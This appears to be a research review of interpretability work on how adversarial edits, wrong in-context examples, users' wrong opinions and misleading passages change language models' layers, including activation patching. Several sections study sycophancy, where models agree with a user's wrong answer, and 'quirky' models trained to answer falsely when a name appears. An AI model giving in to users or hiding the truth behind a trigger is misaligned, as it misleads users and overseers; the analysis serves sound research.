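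Chan and colleagues' output scores allow a rough version of this test. In the smallest GPT-2, the attack at a 5% rate gave an NLL of 5.38 and an output divergence of 0.25. Interpolating between their results for random tokens at 5% and 30% suggests that random edits would reach either score at a rate of about 9%, so on both measures the attack seems to act like random edits at nearly twice its rate.

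At 30%, the attack no longer matches random edits. Its NLL of 11.03 is higher than the 10.24 for random tokens at a 50% rate, but its output divergence is slightly lower (0.64 compared with 0.67). If both scores keep rising with the rate, no rate of random edits would reproduce this combination. But an attack that optimises NLL should raise NLL more than other measures, so the mismatch is only weak evidence for a different process inside the model.

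The best argument for the noise view comes from image classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance to the nearest error is:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

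Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In an image of 3,072 numbers, typical noise of this strength has a total length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise. Ford and colleagues found that the distance to adversarial errors in real networks was close to what the formula predicts from the error rate in noise.

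A rival explanation is based on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If two directions of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.5, activating one feature with strength 1 adds 0.5 to the measured strength of the other. An attack can combine many such side effects to push the network towards the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used these overlaps to calculate the most harmful perturbation for small artificial networks. Real attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it, while random perturbations averaged 0.00. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, based on toy models and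 the image classifier ResNet18.

These two explanations are compatible. Even with a flat boundary, the shortest path to an error lies in a precise direction that random noise almost never takes, so the high similarity scores aren't evidence against the noise view. Superposition may explain why the boundary is so close in that direction.

Some evidence suggests that direction also matters in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states at an early layer of six models without changing their length, then measured the effect near the output. Small rotations had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, larger rotations towards directions for gender or wealth usually had more effect than rotations towards random directions. Across the six models, rotating towards a single concept also had more effect than rotating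 towards a mixture of two, but the difference was small. Their fitted curves imply that an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs only about 5% more push to have the same effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, from layer 3 onwards, GPT-2's loss was more sensitive to changes along the difference between two real hidden states than along random directions.

However, replacing "swan" with a random token like "carpet" moves the model from one real hidden state to another, so random edits probably also move it along meaningful directions rather than random ones. Sensitive directions could explain HotFlip's extra damage only if its tokens move the states further along those directions than random tokens do.

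Training on one kind of edit and testing on the other gives further but ambiguous evidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on random character changes, HotFlip's success rate fell only from 98% to 96%, while training on HotFlip's own edits lowered it to 69%. Random edits may not expose the weaknesses that the attack exploits, or they may be too mild to prepare a classifier for stronger edits of the same kind.

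Limiting attacks to realistic inputs makes them much less effective. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found 90% fewer adversarial errors on a controlled image task when the altered images had to stay within the distribution of real ones. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word in film reviews to be similar to the original and the same part of speech, one or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Attacks on text may therefore get much of their strength from making the input unlike the training data, which random tokens also do.

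A stronger test would match the attack and the random edits on damage as well as position. For each passage, researchers could generate many random versions with the same edited positions and keep those whose output divergence equals the attack's. If CKA, intrinsic dimension and the set of active features then changed in the same way at every layer, adversarial edits would look like unusually damaging random edits. If the attack affected different layers, or pushed the hidden states of many unrelated prompts in the same few directions, that would suggest a different kind of change. The attack should also optimise something other than NLL, so that researchers don't mistake what it was optimised to do for how it changes the layers.

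## At which layers does false or irrelevant content in a prompt take effect?

False content in a well-formed prompt usually starts to affect a model's answer a quarter to just over half of the way through its layers. The depth depends on the model and the measurement. For one 32-layer model that gives in to a user's wrong opinion, estimates range from layer 12 to the last few layers. Irrelevant passages may work differently. In one experiment, they delayed the point at which a fact from the prompt became readable by five to ten layers but hardly changed its peak readability.

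### Wrong examples

A prompt can teach a model a task by giving it labelled examples before the question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled texts and asked them to label a new one. The example labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, so that every sports story might be labelled "business" and every business story "science". The 14 tasks included sentiment, hate speech and topic classification. Eight of the 11 models had only been pretrained and had 410 million to 20 billion parameters. The other three were instruction-tuned versions.

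The average accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 points lower with 40 wrongly labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong. GPT-J was mostly copying the pattern in the examples rather than guessing. On tasks with more than two labels, it was about twice as likely to choose the label implied by the wrong examples as it was without examples.

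Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer. Accuracy was similar for correct and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged. They defined the point of divergence as the layer where the gap first reached half its final size. In GPT-J, this was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. It was at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, and layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B.

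The layer where the split occurred therefore varied more between models than between tasks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that harder concepts appear in deeper layers. If a wrong label could take effect only after the model had worked out the right one, the split should come later when the model judges whether one sentence implies another than when it judges sentiment.

After the split, accuracy with wrong examples fell, so stopping early often gave better answers. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. These are the average accuracies for three models with and without their later layers:

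| Model | Layers kept | Wrong examples, all layers | Wrong examples, early stop | Correct examples, all layers | Correct examples, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 raised its accuracy by 10 points when the prompt contained wrong examples. But the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones shrank only from 28 points to 16, so more than half of it already existed at that layer. In GPT-NeoX, the gap was about 16 points with or without the last 12 layers, so nearly all of it existed by layer 32. The harm from wrong examples therefore looks more like an effect of the middle layers than of the last ones.

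In GPT-J, the damage after layer 16 came mostly from attention. Switching off only the later attention heads raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the later layers entirely, while switching off only the later feedforward networks raised it to 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, switching off the later heads did not improve accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels. In a toy task, the prompt labelled vegetables such as tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model then had to label "beet". Some heads attended from "beet" to the labels of the earlier vegetables and made "sport" more likely. Removing the five GPT-J heads that showed this attention pattern most strongly, about 1% of its heads, reduced the gap by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real tasks. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five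 random heads barely reduced the gap.

Not all overthinking is due to false content, since stopping at the layer of the split also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct. The result also depends on the prompt format. Of 15 formats for one set of film reviews, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling across layers with wrong examples, four did not, and one gave poor results even with correct examples.

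### A user's wrong opinion

A single sentence can also mislead a model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and before each question they added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B".

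On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This average includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the opinion replaced a correct answer. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Wording the opinion as "I believe" instead of "they believe" raised agreement by an average of 13.6%.

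To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to get a score $l$ for each of the four answers at every layer, then rescaled the scores:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Scores are scaled so that the highest-scoring answer always gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in layers 1 to 10. Results for prompts with and without an opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, the model did not first strongly favor the correct answer and then abandon it.

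A second measure, the KL divergence between the lens's full probability distributions for the two prompts, stayed close to zero until the final layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has two stages, first a change of preference and then a deeper change in the representation.

The two measures could differ in this way even if there were only one stage. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 after rescaling, and so do scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10. Rescaling therefore makes a tiny preference look as large as a strong one, while KL divergence stays near zero until the preference is large enough to change the probabilities. The paper also gives two different layers, 23 and 32, for the peak of the KL divergence in Llama. Its patching experiment swapped hidden states at layer 32, the last one, so it can't show at which earlier layer the opinion entered.

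### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a design that separates the user's opinion from the model's own choice of answer. They selected science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after hearing an opinion. Each question had three versions:

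- **Plain:** the question and four answers, with helium correct as option D.
- **Opinion:** the same, but the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen.
- **Swapped labels:** no opinion, but helium is now labelled B and hydrogen D.

The model answers B in both altered versions, but only the opinion leads it to a wrong answer. Swapping the labels therefore shows at which layers the model normally retrieves an answer.

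In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no clear preference before layer 17. The correct answer then rose in the plain version of the prompt, and the user's answer rose in the version that included the user's opinion. The opinion therefore changed which answer appeared but not at what depth.

Chen and colleagues also used activation patching, copying the last token's hidden state from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measuring how much this restored the original answer. Patching had almost no effect before layer 17 in runs with swapped labels, but it began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12 in runs with an opinion. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token about five layers before the logit lens could detect it. The logit lens presumably missed it in those layers because it wasn't yet in the form of a next-token prediction.

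Published estimates for this one model now cover a wide range:

| Measurement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Study | Where the opinion has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying hidden states from the plain run | Chen and colleagues | From about layer 12 |
| Logit lens, probabilities of the four answers | Chen and colleagues | From layer 17 |
| Logit lens, rescaled scores | Wang and colleagues | Layers 16 to 19 |
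| Logit lens, KL divergence | Wang and colleagues | Final layers |

The studies used different questions and prompt wording, which may explain some of the range. But the first two rows come from the same prompts, so the choice of measurement alone can change the apparent depth by about five layers, or 16% of the model's layers.

A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads' output, but not the correct answer. Switching off a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. Chen and colleagues found the same order of events in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although more heads carried the opinion in those models.

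These heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, and eight were also the same for open questions without answer letters. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it.

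This distinction matters for probes that predict sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained such probes on every layer and every head. A head could score well because it carries the user's opinion or because it carries the answer the model is about to give, and these appear at different depths. The representation of sycophancy may also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy on questions with and without a factual answer, and found that the two kinds share more of their representation in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

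### How facts from the prompt reach the question

*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traces how facts move from a passage to the question that follows it in the chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages that supported the truth and 100 that supported a falsehood. For example, one set described Mike Flanagan as a film director and the other as a graphic designer, and each passage was followed by the same question about his occupation.

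The false passages usually led both models to answer incorrectly. The 7B model's accuracy was 80% after true passages and 5% after false ones, and the 70B model's was 84% and 15%.

Ju and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden states of the question's tokens to tell which kind of passage had come before. The question never changed, so a probe could succeed only if attention had brought in information from the passage. Because probes often reached very high accuracy, the researchers used a finer measure called usable information:

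$$I(R \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $R$ is the hidden state. $H(Y)$ is the average surprise at the label, in bits, for a predictor that sees no hidden state, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's average surprise. With four equally likely labels, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of one half has an average surprise of 1 bit, so the usable information is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. The usable information can be negative if the probe is often confidently wrong.

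In lower layers, the information was easiest to read at words closely tied to the fact, such as "Mike" and "occupation". In upper layers, it became as easy, then easier, to read at other tokens, including the word "Answer" and the colon at the end of the prompt. A probe on the last token alone would therefore have detected the false information at a later layer than the one where it first appeared.

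However, these probes separate passages about film from passages about design, so they may detect only that information about the passage's topic has reached the question, not whether the passage is true.

### Irrelevant passages and a possible delay

Ju and colleagues also tested a fact that no model could have learned in training, the password of "the president's laptop". ChatGPT wrote 100 passages for each of four random passwords. The researchers then put up to five irrelevant passages between the password passage and the question. The table shows the usable information, out of a maximum of 2 bits, at the last token of the 70B model, which has 80 layers.

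| Irrelevant passages | Layers 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45–49 | 60–64 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.56 | −0.53 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.77 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.43 |

The model still gave the right password almost every time, but with irrelevant passages in the prompt, the probes could no longer recover it from layers 30 to 39. Ju and colleagues describe this as the middle layers gradually forgetting the password because the irrelevant text interferes with it.

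The irrelevant passages came after the password passage, so they couldn't change its hidden states. They changed the layer at which the password became readable at the end of the question.

Irrelevant passages seem to delay the information more than weaken it. The information first reached half of its peak at layers 35 to 39 without irrelevant passages, at layers 40 to 44 with two to five, and at layers 45 to 49 with one. This shift of 5 to 10 layers is 6% to 13% of the model's depth. The peak stayed between 1.6 and 1.9 bits in every condition.

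Adding more irrelevant text didn't lengthen the delay, which counts against the idea that noise gradually pushes concepts into deeper layers. Perhaps the model finds the password at an earlier layer when its passage comes directly before the question, and any text in between removes this advantage. Placing the irrelevant passages before the password passage would test this, because it would keep the prompt the same length and the password next to the question.

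The result also comes from a single invented fact in one model. If each condition used the same split as the other experiments, each probe was trained on 320 passages and tested on only 80. LLaMA 2 70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so these probes could easily overfit, and the negative scores suggest that some did. The delay needs confirmation with more facts and more data.

### A name that decides whether the answer is true

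The studies of wrong examples and opinions show when false content reaches the answer, but not whether the model still represents the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 yes-or-no tasks, which produced 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob".

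In the addition task, Bob mistakenly adds one to the first digit of the sum. The correct answer to 23 + 45 is 68, so the model should mark 68 as true and 78 as false for Alice, and do the opposite for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. They differ on Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe learned. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUC of 1 means the probe matches the truth, and an AUC of 0 means it matches Bob's answers.

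Probes in early layers detected little of either the truth or the model's output. In the middle layers, they mostly followed the truth, even though the model's output was false. In later layers, some probes began to follow the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the first layer where a probe reached 95% of its best gain over chance on Alice's prompts. For example, if the best AUC was 0.90, they chose the first layer with an AUC of at least 0.88. At this layer, the best method recovered 89% of the difference between a probe that follows Bob and one that follows the truth. It recovered 75% when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones.

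The truth can still be decoded from the final layer on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained new probes on these prompts with the correct labels, the probes recovered the truth from that layer with an average AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The late layers therefore did not replace the truth with Bob's answer. They only changed the representation along the direction used by a probe trained on Alice's prompts.

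These models are a special case because they learned to give both answers to the same questions, with one name switching between them. Computing the truth before deciding how to answer would be useful for a model trained this way. The form of training also matters somewhat. Most of the models were trained with LoRA, which makes small additions to the weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the difference on hard questions, compared with 76% when the same models were trained with LoRA.

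### Do early layers really stay the same?

Clean and misleading prompts appear to agree in early layers partly because of where and how researchers measure. The hidden states at the false words differ from the start, but the change has to travel to the last token, as with other perturbations. The logit lens can also miss real differences, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B at layers where patching found an effect.

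There is better evidence that false content changes the answer only from the middle layers onwards. The pattern appears with both wrong examples and wrong opinions, across several model families. This makes sense because a false claim can't compete with the right answer until the model has started to retrieve it. Typos, by contrast, interfere with the early layers, where models build words from tokens.

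Late layers don't follow the prompt completely, at least in the quirky models. It is less clear whether the truth also stays readable up to the last layer in ordinary models when they give in to a user. Chen and colleagues found that the heads that retrieve the answer switched to encoding the user's choice, but each head contributes only part of the residual stream. Training probes for the correct answer on the full hidden states, using only prompts where the model gave in, would settle this.

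Nearly all of these results come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, many of them released in 2023 or earlier. The exception is the evidence for a delay, which comes from LLaMA 2 70B. In the comparison of correct and wrong examples, overthinking didn't seem to depend on model size between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, but none of these studies tested whether the same layers matter in much larger models.

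## Which layers carry the effect of a perturbation through to the answer?

Researchers can often undo a perturbation's effect by restoring hidden states from the clean prompt, either at the edited words in early to middle layers or at the end of the prompt in later layers. The exact layers depend on how they perturb the prompt and score the answer. This technique, called activation patching, tests whether the model uses the information in a layer, which a probe can't establish.

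### Copying a clean state into an altered run

Suppose the clean prompt is "a young swan is a" and the altered one is "a young goose is a", with five tokens each. Activation patching then takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the output, which should favour "gosling".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one hidden state with the saved clean one and let the remaining layers run as usual.

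If "cygnet" returns in the third run, the copied state carried enough information to produce it. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where a clean state helps restore the answer.

Two corners of that map are known in advance. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at position 3, so restoring the embedding there reproduces the clean run exactly. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last position alone, so restoring the state there must also give the clean prediction. In between, information about the swan has to travel from position 3 to position 5. Patching can show at what depth it moves and which components move it.

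The copied state has to come from the matching position, which rules out most typos. Chan and colleagues therefore patched only prompts with random token substitution or shuffling. Garg and Beck used only word replacements and misspellings that left the length unchanged. At every fifth layer, they compared the effect of restoring the damaged positions with the effect of restoring all the others.

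Chan and colleagues measured how much of the damage a patch repairs with this formula:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{altered}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{altered}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $O$ is any score of the output, such as NLL. Random tokens at a 30% rate raised the smallest GPT-2's NLL from 3.9 to 8.6. If restoring one component lowered it to 8.1, the recovery would be (8.1 − 8.6) / (3.9 − 8.6), or about 11%. If the patch instead raised the NLL to 8.8, the recovery would be −4%. The formula is unreliable when the perturbation did little harm. With a clean NLL of 3.9 and an altered one of 4.0, lowering the NLL by 0.05 would count as 50% recovery.

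### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to find where a model recalls facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of changing the words. They then restored the clean hidden states one at a time.

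In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. As expected, they also found a late site at the prompt's last token in the final layers.

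The early site is about a third of the way up the model rather than at the first layer, probably because the name spans several tokens. The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", and the embedding of "le" doesn't identify the building. Restoring that embedding has little effect while the rest of the name is still noisy. By layer 15 of the clean run, attention has gathered the whole name at that position, much as models combine the pieces of a split word at its last token.

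At the early site, restoring the output of feedforward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues repeated the test with the feedforward networks at that position frozen in their noisy state, restoring hidden states in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. They concluded that feedforward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

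### Noise and word swaps point to different layers

Adding Gaussian noise to a prompt's embeddings creates inputs that no real prompt produces. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this corruption with swapping the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 such pairs in GPT-2 XL and restored the original feedforward outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

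Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise to a word breaks mechanisms that swapping it for another word leaves intact. Their evidence comes from the smallest GPT-2 and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". A few attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", these heads attended to "John" instead, which was now the correct answer. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that guide them fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

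Noise doesn't always produce a more concentrated effect than swapping tokens. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the opposite was true, so Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the results from noise as illusions.

The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring feedforward layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Restoring single layers produced only a fairly weak peak. A feedforward peak "at layer 15" in a map made by restoring several layers at once is therefore a joint effect of several layers around layer 15.

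Even the position that seems most important depends on the score. Zhang and Nanda compared probability with logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, before softmax. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
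|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters most under both corruptions when the effect is measured by probability, but with logit difference its lead nearly vanishes for swaps and reverses for noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same increase in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend computing several metrics and generally trust logit difference most. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the logit difference and looks like recovery.

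Patching finds the parts of the model that respond to whatever differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching between this prompt and its Italian translation would locate where the model represents the language, while patching between it and "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. Replacing "swan" with "goose" traces where the model handles the species, while misspelling "swan" traces where it recognizes the word. These two experiments could identify different layers of the same model, which would not mean that any concept had moved between layers.

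### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies clean states into an altered run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies altered states into a clean run to test whether the clean states they replace are necessary for the answer.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there detects the combination. If random words replace both, restoring only the head's output doesn't help, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, whereas noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. However, noising misses components that have a backup. If either of two heads can supply a name, breaking one changes little.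 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Meng and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda, and Chan and colleagues all copied clean states into altered runs. Their maps therefore show where a clean state is enough to restore the answer, but other layers may be just as necessary. A clean hidden state from layer 15 also depends on the 14 clean layers before it. If it restores the answer, the information was present by layer 15, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

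### Attention heads that restore GPT-2's predictions

Chan and colleagues tested which kinds of attention head carry the effect of noise by patching each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. They restored each head's output and compared the resulting recovery with four scores for what the head normally does.

The most informative was the copying score, which measures whether a head makes the token it attends to more likely as the next token. For each head, Chan and colleagues used this matrix:

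$$C = E\,W_V W_O\,W_U$$

Here $E$ contains the token embeddings, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's own weights, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The row for "swan" gives the score the head would add to each token in the vocabulary if it attended only to "swan". If "swan" gets one of the five highest scores, the head counts as copying it. The copying score is the share of tokens that pass this test, estimated from a random sample of 5,000. By chance it would be about 0.01%. The test uses plain embeddings as input, so it is probably a rougher guide to heads in later layers, which receive hidden states that contain much more information.

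These are the rank correlations between each score and the recovery of NLL:

| What the head normally does | Random tokens | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the token it attends to | 0.736 | 0.603 |
| Attends to the previous token | 0.147 | −0.011 |
| Attends to an earlier copy of the token | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Attends to what followed an earlier copy (induction) | −0.153 | −0.017 |

Noise tends to spread the attention of induction heads more widely, but restoring those heads didn't repair the predictions especially well. How strongly a head reacts to a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it carries the effect. The search for typo heads has the same problem, since it began with the heads whose attention changed most.

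One plausible explanation is that copying heads pass the wrong tokens on to the output after random substitution, and restoring those heads brings the original tokens back. Shuffling keeps all the original tokens in the text, which could be why the correlation is weaker in that case.

Chan and colleagues don't claim that copying causes the recovery. The correlations in the table treat 16 measurements of each head as separate observations, and heads could differ in recovery because they are in different layers or have larger weights. A second analysis used one average per head and controlled for layer and weight matrix size. The correlation was still 0.733 for random tokens (95% interval 0.618 to 0.822) and 0.505 for shuffling (0.356 to 0.643), so layer and weight size can't explain most of the relationship.

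But patching a head restores its whole output, not just the part that copies. Heads with high copying scores may influence the model's output more for some other reason, which Chan and colleagues accept as a possible explanation. The intervals reflect only the variation between heads, so they don't show whether the result would hold for other passages, random edits or models. A direct test would restore the part of a head's output that favours the attended token separately from the rest. If copying matters, restoring that part should account for most of the recovery.

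### Typos and rewording in larger models

Labiosa and colleagues patched models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on prompts with typos, scanning errors and similar noise. They selected problems that a model solved from the clean prompt but not from the noisy one, then counted how many it solved after they restored one layer. In Phi-3.5, restoring a layer helped most at layers 1 to 8, and the benefit disappeared by layer 18. In Llama-3-8B, the benefit peaked at layer 1 and lasted until layer 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the benefit depended less on the choice of layer. Restoring a layer in the first third of the model recovered 73% of the failures, compared with 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third.

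The method itself partly causes an early peak. If the patch covers the misspelt words, patching an early layer can fix them before attention spreads the error to other tokens. These results are good evidence that the damage starts early, but they don't show that early layers are unusually fragile.

In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoration tended to help less at layers where noise changed the hidden states more, with correlations across layers of −0.72 to −0.88. This is almost expected for Llama, because the difference between clean and noisy states grows with depth while the benefit of restoration fades. It is more surprising for Phi-3.5, where the difference, like the benefit, tends to be largest in the early layers. Neighbouring layers are so similar that Labiosa and colleagues put the effective sample size at only 3 to 5 per model, so the exact correlations mean little.

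Results varied much more between models when rewritten prompts were patched. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names or number formats in school maths problems, for example writing "$5" as "5 dollars". For each of three models, they took 60 problems that the model solved only in the original wording. They then restored the hidden states at the changed tokens to their values from the original wording, one layer at a time. This recovered 43 of the 60 answers in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues conclude that such failures pass through a narrow pathway in Llama but are spread over many layers in the other two models.

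Two comparisons make that conclusion doubtful. Han and colleagues also switched off one feedforward block at a time, which restores no clean information at all. Labiosa and colleagues, for their part, checked their own method by restoring every layer at once, which should recover nearly every answer:

| Model | One clean layer restored (Han and colleagues) | One feedforward block off (Han and colleagues) | All layers restored (Labiosa and colleagues) |
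|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | At most 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 67% |

In all three models, deleting a block rescued more answers than restoring clean states did. Many of these answers may be so close to flipping that almost any disturbance can correct them, particularly when there are around 30 layers to try. Similarly, Labiosa and colleagues recovered 20.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's failures by patching in random noise. Han and colleagues recovered almost nothing in the same models where even a complete patch often failed, though the two studies used different perturbations and different versions of Mistral. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the patching procedure. Mismatched positions are one likely reason, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can differ in length. Patching in states from an unrelated problem would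 show how many of Llama's 43 recoveries depend on the clean information.

Changes in word order may act over a wider range of layers. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) restored clean states in reordered Hindi and Malayalam questions and found the largest effects between layers 5 and 25.

### A layer that restores the answer may be a poor place for a fix

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for their editing method, ROME, by finding where patching restores a model's answers. ROME changes the weights of one feedforward network so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

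*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

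ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This leaves little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods and with stricter scores, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, so ROME's high scores can't fully explain the results.

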